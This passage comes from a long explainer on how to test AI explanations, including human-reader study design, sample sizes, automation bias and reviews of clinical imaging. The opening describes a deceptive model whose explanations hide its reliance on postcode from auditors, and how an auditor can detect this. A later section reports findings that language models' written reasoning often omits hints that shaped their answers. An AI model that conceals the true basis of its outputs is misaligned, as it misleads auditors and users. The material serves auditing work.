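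Repeating the explanation with a new seed does not expose the deception, because the system still applies the harmless rule to the altered copies. An auditor who receives only the explanations is unlikely to notice. To detect the deception, she needs real records with the outputs the system gave at the time, and permission to run the deployed version on records she chooses. She also needs proof that the version she tests is the one in use, such as a digital fingerprint of the model file.

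The auditor can then look for pairs of real patients with nearly the same blood results but different postcodes. If their risk estimates often differ widely while the explanations give postcode a score of zero, the explanations are suspect. She can also change only the postcode in a real record to that of a plausible neighbour, since such a record is hard to recognise as altered. Neither check is conclusive, because a careful developer may have trained the detector on similar records. With access to the code and weights, she could look for the hidden component directly. Filling in absent values from similar real records also makes the attack harder.

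### Testing reasons written by a language model

When an explanation is a paragraph of text, the most direct test is to change something in the input that should not affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. For example, a tester might add the sentence "a senior colleague thinks the answer is B" to a medical question. If the model switches to B and its written explanation mentions only the symptoms, the explanation has omitted something that influenced the answer. Randomising weights or deleting pixels is of little use for testing written explanations.

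Suppose the tester adds the hint to 1,000 questions and 200 answers switch to B. A language model's answers often vary from run to run, so the tester also repeats the questions without the hint, and 20 answers switch to B by chance. The hint accounts for about 180 of the changes. If the written reasons mention the hint in 45 of the 200 cases, they disclose its influence at most a quarter of the time (45 out of 180).

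Chen, Benton and colleagues ran tests of this kind with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so these rates should not be applied to current ones.

A second study from 2025, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tested models without hints. It used pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with plausible arguments for each. The rate of these contradictions was up to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and well below 1% for the strongest reasoning models in the study. The low rate is compatible with the result for hints, because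 a model can answer ordinary questions consistently and still fail to mention an unusual influence on its answer.

Malmqvist's experiments with adjectives suggested that a prompt's wording can also influence a model's answers. A hospital could rephrase its prompts several ways and check whether the answers change while the stated reasons stay the same.

Another test changes the explanation instead of the input. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes scrambling an explanation that forms part of the model's own calculation and checking whether the output changes. With a language model, the tester can insert an error into the written reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that step, or it may have corrected the error.

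Tests that change the input can prove that a written reason is incomplete but not that it is complete, because they cover only the influences the tester thought to try. A planted marker likewise covers only one kind of shortcut. A hospital that uses written reasons should therefore check them against the patient's record and keep separate test results for each version of the model.

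## Testing whether explanations improve human decisions

An explanation can pass every test of how accurately it reflects the model without improving a radiologist's decisions. To find out whether it helps, the hospital needs an experiment whose main outcome is how often readers, the people who judge the cases, decide correctly. Asking readers whether they find the explanations useful costs less, but people can like an explanation that doesn't make them more accurate.

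### Why the study needs three arms

In a trial, an arm is a set of decisions made under one condition. The hospital needs three arms. Readers see only the film in the no-AI arm, the film and the classifier's estimate in the output-only arm, and the film, the estimate and the heat map in the explanation arm. The explanation's effect is the difference between the explanation arm and the output-only arm. A study that compares only "no AI" with "AI plus explanation" can't separate the effect of the heat map from the effect of the estimate.

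A fraud study shows how misleading the shorter comparison can be. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which three professional analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. Each of the seven arms contained 500 transactions, and the table shows five of these arms.

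| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost to wrong decisions | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

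A study with only the data arm and the LIME arm would have reported a gain of 6.6 percentage points from "AI with explanations". The model score accounts for 5.6 of those points. The remaining point could easily be chance, because with 500 decisions per arm the margin of error on such a difference is about 5 points either way. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, which compared anaesthetists who had predictions and SHAP explanations with anaesthetists who had neither.

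The last row is a placebo, in which analysts saw randomly chosen features. They did about as well as analysts who saw features chosen by LIME. If LIME had raised accuracy, the placebo would have helped to show whether the content of the explanation mattered or whether any extra panel on the screen made analysts more careful.

The LIME arm had the highest accuracy but also lost the most revenue. A missed fraud costs the retailer more than a blocked sale, and Amarasinghe and colleagues set the penalty for a missed fraud at three times the transaction's value. Neither difference from the score-only arm was statistically significant, but the ranking of the arms depends on the measure. The hospital should therefore decide before the study how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics count as much as one missed pneumonia.

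The analysts in the fraud study worked through the arms in a fixed order, starting with the data alone, so practice may explain some of the differences in speed. The hospital can avoid this by randomising the order.

The study should also score the classifier alone on the same films, which takes no reader time. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. That comparison has the same flaw as the two-arm study, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments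 with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Including cases where the AI is wrong

Readers can over-rely on the classifier only when its output is wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, it will make about two or three errors on 25 randomly chosen films, too few to measure how a reader handles them. The hospital should therefore decide in advance what share of the test films the classifier will have misclassified, and select films on which it made real mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, choosing puzzles so that each participant saw six correct and four incorrect AI answers, all unaltered.

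Adding extra classifier errors to a study distorts readers' overall accuracy. Suppose a heat map raises readers' accuracy from 95% to 97% on films that the classifier gets right, and lowers it from 40% to 34% on films that it gets wrong. The heat map would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in a study where 40% of the outputs are wrong, but raise it by 1.2 points in a clinic where 10% are wrong. The hospital should report results for the two groups of films separately, then weight them by the classifier's real error rate.

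Readers may also behave differently once they notice how often the AI fails or how common the disease is. In an earlier experiment with the same retailer, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), half the transactions were fraudulent. The analysts' accuracy fell when they saw the model score and largely recovered when they saw explanations. When Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15%, both effects disappeared. They also changed other parts of the design, so the fraud rate may not be the only cause.

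### Measuring reliance and automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, including when the advice is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a judgement, showing the AI's output and asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four possible outcomes when the first judgement and the output differ. The table applies them to an invented reader who judges 100 films, 20 of which the classifier gets wrong.

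| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Outcome | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 6 |

On the other 73 films, the reader agrees with the classifier from the start, so her answers can't be used to measure reliance. Both are right on 65 of these films and wrong on 8.

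In the 12 cases where this reader was right at first and the classifier was wrong, she switched to the wrong answer 3 times, an over-reliance rate of 25%. If the hospital hadn't recorded her first answers, it would know only that she ended up agreeing with 11 of the 20 wrong outputs. It might then report a rate of 55%, although she had made 8 of those mistakes before seeing the output. The AI still raised her overall accuracy from 77% to 83%. To find out whether the heat map adds to automation bias, the hospital compares the over-reliance rate in the explanation arm with the rate in the output-only arm.

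However, asking for a first answer changes how people use the AI. If the finished product will show the estimate as soon as the film opens, the study should too, and use the no-AI arm to estimate what readers would have decided alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) takes this approach to the review of court cases. It counts how often assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on questions that unassisted reviewers got right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more accuracy from correct recommendations than they lost to over-reliance.

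Studies need to measure time and confidence separately, with the same questions in every arm. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps and recorded accuracy and confidence at each. Accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after the AI's answer appeared and 48.8% after an explanation appeared. Average confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81, so it rose only after the explanation appeared, when accuracy did not improve. The explanation always came last, so some of the rise may be due to seeing the puzzle a third time.

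### How many readers the study needs

Suppose readers are right 80% of the time with the output alone, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 85% with the explanation. For independent decisions, the number needed in each arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power). With $p_1=0.80$ and $p_2=0.85$, the formula gives about 900 decisions per arm. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take about 3,800 per arm.

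Decisions by one reader are not independent, because a skilled radiologist tends to be right on many films and a weak one wrong on many. If each reader judges $m$ films and any two of her decisions have a correlation of $\rho$, the hospital has to multiply the number of decisions by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If each reader judges 25 films and the correlation between decisions by the same reader is 0.05, the required sample size increases by a factor of 2.2. Each arm then needs about 2,000 decisions, or 80 readers, so the three arms need 240 readers in total. Ignoring the correlation makes the estimates look more precise than they are, a problem that *The use of the cluster randomized crossover design in clinical trials* warns about for medical trials in general.

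Few hospitals can recruit 240 radiologists. They need far fewer if each reader works under every condition, because her general skill then affects all the arms alike and mostly cancels out. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a factor for designs of this kind, which for readers and films becomes

$$1+(m-1)\rho-m\eta,$$

where $m$ is now the number of films per condition and $\eta$ is the correlation between one reader's decisions under different conditions. With $m=25$, $\rho=0.05$ and $\eta=0.04$, the factor falls to 1.2. Each arm then needs about 1,080 decisions, and 44 readers can supply them for all three arms if each judges 75 films. If $\eta$ is only 0.02, the study needs 62 readers.

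In this version a reader sees different films in each condition, so the hospital should rotate the films between conditions to keep one condition from getting the easy ones. The formula also doesn't account for a hard film being hard for everyone. If all 44 readers judge the same 75 films, a few unusual films can sway the result, so the analysis has to allow for differences between films as well as between readers.

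In a fully crossed design, every reader judges every film under every condition. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes this design as the most efficient choice for a given number of readers and cases. Readers may remember a film, though, so radiology studies often leave at least a month between two readings of it, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. A break does not remove every effect of the earlier condition. A radiologist who has learned from heat maps that the classifier reacts to the scanner's marker will still know this when she later works without them, which makes the heat maps look less useful than they were.

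The sample size for over-reliance has to be calculated separately, because over-reliance can only be measured on wrong outputs. If a fifth of the outputs are wrong, an arm with 2,000 decisions by 80 readers contains 400 decisions on wrong outputs. By the same formulas, that is enough to detect a rise of about 11 percentage points in how often readers accept wrong outputs, for instance from 40% to 51%. The study could miss a smaller rise that is still harmful.

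The correlations and the starting accuracy have to come from a pilot study because they vary widely between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which presents a framework for testing explanations with users, calculated the sample size for the same six-condition comparison on two data sets and got 154 for one and 22,395 for the other. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that more than 88% of the quantitative user studies it reviewed did not justify their sample size.

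### The 2026 audit of eight Shapley variants

The audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, consumer credit, income, home-equity loans and payment fraud. For each case, participants saw the underlying data and a risk score from one of two models. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short written reasons based on them. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

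Every participant worked under several conditions in random order, without knowing which version was on the screen. The control condition showed the risk score without an explanation. Every condition included the AI, so the audit measures the effect of adding explanations to the score, but not whether the score itself helped.

Participants vary in skill and cases in difficulty, so the researchers estimated the effect of each version with mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that allows for such differences. They also adjusted for the data set, the participant's experience, and the risk model's uncertainty and error on the case. The table gives the results as odds ratios, with 95% intervals for accuracy calculated from the published standard errors. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the control, and a ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. Clarity had no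 control condition, so its ratios compare each version with the average.

| How the version fills in an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With the feature's average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With any value in a set range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From random records | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 | 1.18 |
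| From random records, each feature separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From similar records | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered records with a different output | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and all eight intervals for the odds ratio include 1. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the highest estimate, 1.19, would raise that to about 83%, and the lowest, 0.76, would lower it to about 75%. The estimates average 0.95, so they show no sign of a general benefit.

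The audit still does not rule out a useful gain, because five of the eight intervals include 1.42, the rise the hospital wants to detect. If the reviews were spread evenly over the nine conditions, each condition had about 415 reviews, less than half of the 900 independent decisions needed to detect that rise.

All eight ratios for confidence are above 1, but only three are clearly so: those for filling in with the average, from similar records and from altered records. The interval for a fourth, records in a chosen range, only just excludes 1. A ratio of 1.58 means that if people were strongly confident in 40% of decisions without an explanation, they would be strongly confident in about 51% with one. Two versions also lengthened median review times, by 16% for filling in with zero and 11% for values in a set range.

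Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but they did not measure how often an explanation led someone to accept a wrong score, and participants can feel surer without changing their decisions. The strongest influence on accuracy was the risk model's error. For each unit of error on the audit's scale, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%. People may have followed the model into its mistakes, or the cases that were hard for the model may also have been hard for them. A comparison group without AI would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

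The researchers also checked whether offline measures, which need no human readers, predict how people perceive an explanation. The version that filled in zeros did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the least clear. The version that drew on records in a chosen range did best on the insertion test, but participants also found it confusing. Across all the reviews, none of the offline measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. This analysis did not cover accuracy, so it does not show whether the measures predict whether an explanation helps people.

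### Evidence from other tasks and users

The audit is most relevant to a hospital that wants to show SHAP charts beside a risk score, because the task is similar and one of the data sets was medical. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results may differ for images and language. A broader meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), also found that explanations add little to what people gain from the AI's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

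In a second experiment with 100 people, Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of help with visual puzzles. Participants solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding a heat map or a written explanation made no significant difference. With only 20 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The third experiment gave a different result. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation from a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. They also did better than the AI, which got 60% right. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the answer-only group.

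Written explanations don't always have this effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. The difference may be that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while a chart that attributes 8 points of risk to potassium gives a doctor no comparable way to check the estimate.

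Most studies of reliance also test people who don't do the task for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Experts may therefore be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest, but so few studies have tested them that a hospital should measure the bias in its own staff.

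These accuracy figures measure decisions about whether to accept an output, so they don't apply to an engineer who uses a heat map to look for a fault. To test whether heat maps help her, researchers would plant known faults in a detector and measure how many she identifies correctly, and how quickly, with and without the heat maps.

### Interfaces that reduce over-reliance

The best-supported way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. Interfaces can require a judgement before showing the AI's output, or show the output only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these cognitive forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. People liked them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that helped,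 and explanations based on features or examples among those that had no effect.

Asking people for their own judgement first can also lead them to ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis rarely revised it when the AI disagreed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar pattern among experts whose AI was more accurate than they were. The reader in the earlier example gained 9 right answers from the classifier and lost 3, a net gain of 6. If committing first cut her losses to 1 but her gains to 4, her net gain would be only 3. The hospital might still prefer asking first if that prevents the more dangerous mistakes, and it can find out by testing both orders in the same study.

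Another option is to let the AI decide only when it is confident. Cohen and colleagues applied this rule to the existing answers from their second experiment, using the AI's answer when its most likely answer had a much higher probability than the next, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same participants decided every case. The rule still needs to be tested on new people and new cases. It also depends on the AI's probabilities being reliable, which a hospital can check against confirmed diagnoses without using an explanation method.

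## Validating explanations in healthcare

A hospital reviewing a vendor's evidence for an AI explanation should check what the studies measured. Researchers can compare a heat map with the region a doctor would mark, ask clinicians what they think of it, measure whether it makes their diagnoses more accurate, or follow its use with real patients. A good result in one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result in the next.

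| Level | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with regions that experts marked | The map can point to the finding | Whether the classifier used that region |
| Expert ratings | Clinicians can read the explanation and would accept it | Whether they understand it correctly or diagnose better with it |
| Effect on diagnosis in test cases | The explanation improves decisions under test conditions | Whether the effect survives in a busy clinic |
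| Live care | The product helps where the hospital uses it | How much the explanation contributes, unless some clinicians get the AI without it |

### Overlap with regions marked by radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven ways of drawing heat maps, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. One group of radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray.

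To score a map, researchers choose a cut-off that turns it into a region. As with lists of top features, the overlap is the area shared by the region and the radiologist's outline, divided by the total area they cover. If the map highlights 60 square centimetres, the radiologist outlines 40 and the two regions share 30, the overlap is 30/70, or 0.43. With a lower cut-off, the map might cover the whole outline but spread over 120 square centimetres, and the overlap would fall to 40/120, or 0.33. Saporta and colleagues also recorded the hit rate, how often the map's brightest point lies inside the outline. This measure doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a map can score a hit even if it misses a second nodule.

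Agreement with an expert's outline measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the classifier. If the classifier relies on a portable scanner's marker, a map that correctly shows this has zero overlap with the expert's outline.

Overlap is the right measure if the vendor claims that the map shows where the disease is. The hospital can then test the map like any other tool for locating disease and count its misses separately for each kind and size of finding. An overall average would hide poor results on small nodules, where a radiologist would most want help.

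### What expert ratings measure

Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, asked staff to rate explanations of a network that sorts white blood cells into six types. To produce the explanations, the researchers measured features that haematologists look for, such as the size of the cell, the roundness of its nucleus and the number of lobes. They trained a second model, a random forest of 150 decision trees, to reproduce the network's answers from these measurements. SHAP then scored the features for the forest, and any gap between the two models went into a remainder labelled "other reasons":

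$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i+\bigl[f(x)-r(x)\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the network's probability for the chosen cell type, $r$ is the forest's, $\phi_0$ is the forest's baseline and the $\phi_i$ are its SHAP values. If the network gives a cell a 95% probability of being a basophil and the forest gives 90%, the explanation attributes the difference of 5 percentage points to other reasons.

Nine haematologists and laboratory technologists looked at 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation, and said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. They agreed or somewhat agreed in 157 of 162 answers (96.9%). Three of the five disagreements were about the same cell.

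This result measures plausibility, and the design of the explanation made a high score likely. The researchers took its features from standard haematology, so it can include only reasons that haematologists already accept. Suppose the network recognised basophils partly by a staining fault common on basophil slides. The forest could still reach the same answer from size and colour, the remainder would stay small, and the staff would approve an explanation that omits the fault. The forest matched 98.9% of the network's classifications, but two models can give the same answers using different evidence. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not rule out shortcuts.

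The remainder is still useful as a warning. It averaged 0.04 when both models were right and was much larger in the 1.1% of cases where at least one was wrong. The researchers suggest that staff check any cell with a remainder above 0.1 more closely.

Clinicians' high ratings of an explanation don't prove that they understood it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 27 ophthalmologists with six kinds of AI output, in which the doctors often overestimated how well they had understood. A hospital can instead test understanding with questions that have right answers. For example, it can ask radiologists whether the model's estimate would fall if the highlighted patch were clear, then edit the image and run the model again.

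Clinicians' preferences are useful for designing the screen that shows an explanation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about three explanations of the same patient's risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because they could read its chart quickly. They found anchors superficial and valued counterfactuals for suggesting actions. Haas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals need careful limits before anyone bases treatment on them, since a change that lowers the model's estimate may not help the patient. The study did not measure clinicians' decisions.

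The preferred format also depends on the specialty. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians explanations of a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of their reviews, but emergency physicians did so in only 44%. One emergency physician liked a small decision tree because it resembled the flowcharts he already followed. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the task spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on each tree. The researchers caution that an explanation this easy to read may also encourage people to accept the model's output too readily.

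### The 2026 review of 51 imaging studies

Many medical studies that use explanations never ask clinicians about them. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half of these studies did not evaluate the explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed only imaging studies that involved clinicians and found 51, with a median of 10 participants. The table shows results from studies that measured each outcome directly.

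| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI may be wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row matters most for automation bias, but it contains only six studies. Two found a benefit and two found harm. Cabitza led both studies that found a benefit, and they included only 16 and 10 clinicians.

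The review covers 51 studies, but its risk-of-bias ratings add up to 52, with 31 studies rated high, 13 moderate and 8 low. The counts of study designs also add up to 52, so the reviewers probably counted one study twice. They describe all eight low-risk studies individually, so the error must be in the other two groups. At least 30 of the 51 studies therefore have a high risk of bias, and the overall judgement stands. The ratings partly reflect study size, because the reviewers rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, whatever its design.

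A bigger problem for the review's conclusions is that its row for diagnostic decisions mixes studies that compared AI plus explanations with AI alone and studies that compared it with no AI at all. The studies with no AI in the comparison group can't isolate the explanation's effect.

The review's total of 861 clinicians also includes 118 participants from a 2022 experiment by Mertes and colleagues, which was designed for medical non-experts, according to its title. That experiment is the review's strongest evidence for counterfactual explanations. Participants who saw altered images rated them better than LIME and another attribution method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The result doesn't show that doctors would agree or that the images would improve anyone's diagnoses.

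### Effects on diagnostic accuracy

Jin and colleagues (2024) studied brain tumour grading and separated the contribution of the AI's answer from that of the heat map. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well.

| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
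| Scan and AI output | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI output and heat map | 88.5% |

If every neurosurgeon graded every scan, there were 875 judgements in each condition. On that assumption, the AI's answer added about 46 correct judgements and the heat map about seven more, and the heat map's gain was not statistically significant. The review still lists the study among its positive results, with a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%.

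When the neurosurgeons changed a judgement after seeing the heat map, the change was wrong 31% of the time. If they were choosing between two grades, these figures imply that about 19 judgements changed, or about 2% of the total, with 13 changing for the better and six for the worse. The explanation always came last, as in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, and this order may account for some of the changes.

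More detailed explanations can be less useful to clinicians. In a 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer saw increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location and then a more elaborate map. Accuracy was lower with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI display, and the clinicians found them harder to understand.

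Better explanation methods might not reduce clinicians' reliance on wrong AI suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) designed explanations for mammograms by hand, so errors by an explanation algorithm could not affect the result. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), physicians did not look at explanations any more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe, which may be one reason.

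Other experiments found higher accuracy. In one described by Haas and colleagues, heat maps made radiologists more accurate overall, although those who saw the maps overruled wrong outputs less often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found higher accuracy, but included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people follow advice more often raises their accuracy, even if it would also make them follow bad advice.

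### What happens when the AI is wrong

Bergomi and colleagues chose wrong predictions for half of their cases, and the clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time on average. This figure covers all the cases, although Ud Din's review presents it as compliance with the wrong predictions. In 50 of the ten clinicians' 100 reviews, the prediction was wrong. The clinicians agreed with the model in 86 reviews, and at most 50 of those could involve correct predictions, so they must have accepted the wrong prediction in at least 36 of the 50 reviews, or 72%.

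Even that figure doesn't prove that explanations caused over-reliance, because every clinician saw explanations in every case. The five correct predictions also came first, which gave clinicians reason to trust the model before its first mistake. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, but some patients were borderline, so a clinician who agreed with the model may have had sound reasons to disagree with the hospital.

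*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports a larger American experiment that had a comparison group without explanations. It randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from a model with a built-in bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heat maps with the predictions. For the biased model, the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

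Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may not have helped. At the hospital with the portable scanner, a faithful map may highlight the marker in the corner, and a doctor may still accept the estimate. The participants were not radiologists, who might notice an irrelevant region more readily, so the hospital should test its own readers on films where the classifier relied on the marker.

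Wrong advice from language models causes similar losses in diagnostic performance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, even though both groups had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

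The Pakistani trial measures the harm from wrong advice, but not the separate effect of the model's written reasons for that advice. Measuring that effect would require a trial arm in which doctors see only the recommended diagnosis. Doctors can check the reasons against the patient's notes, but a fluent argument may leave out the finding that contradicts it.

### Explanations that use examples and concepts

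An example-based explanation shows similar past cases or an altered version of the patient's image. A concept-based explanation describes the evidence in medical terms, such as whether an anatomical landmark is visible. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that both kinds look more promising than attribution methods, which highlight pixels.

In a 2024 study by Cabitza and colleagues, showing 16 clinicians similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. A second study by the same group gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis instead of the usual single prediction, which improved both accuracy and the match between the clinicians' trust and the AI's reliability. Both designs made clinicians compare alternatives before deciding, so the benefit may come from the extra thinking rather than the examples. A hospital could test this by adding a group that must write down an alternative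 diagnosis but sees no examples.

Prostate MRI is a rare case in which different types of explanation have been tested on the same task. Gulum and colleagues found in 2022 that attribution maps did not help ten radiologists detect lesions. In a 2024 study by the same group, ten radiologists rated such maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. By contrast, in a 2023 study by Hamm and colleagues, seven radiologists who used interactive, concept-based explanations scored scans more accurately on PI-RADS, the standard scale for suspected prostate cancer. The studies used different models and designs, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference.

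In the largest concept-based study, Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who judged them useful in about three quarters of cases. These opinions support further testing but don't establish a gain in accuracy.

Examples can also create false confidence. In a 2024 study by Gallée and colleagues, six clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect outputs when they saw prototypes and scores for medical attributes. The review discusses this result under attribution methods, although it lists prototypes as example-based, so its contrast between the two types of method is weaker than it appears.

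A hospital that shows similar cases also has to check how similarity is measured. If the pneumonia classifier relies on the scanner's marker, its own measure of similarity may retrieve other films with that marker. A radiologist who looks only at the lungs will see several sick patients and feel reassured. If the screen also shows which scanner took each film, she may notice that they all came from the portable one.

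### Using heat maps to find shortcuts

Heat maps have worked better as a tool for developers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that seemed to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly but did much worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Many training sets had taken X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so any feature that identified the source also predicted the disease.

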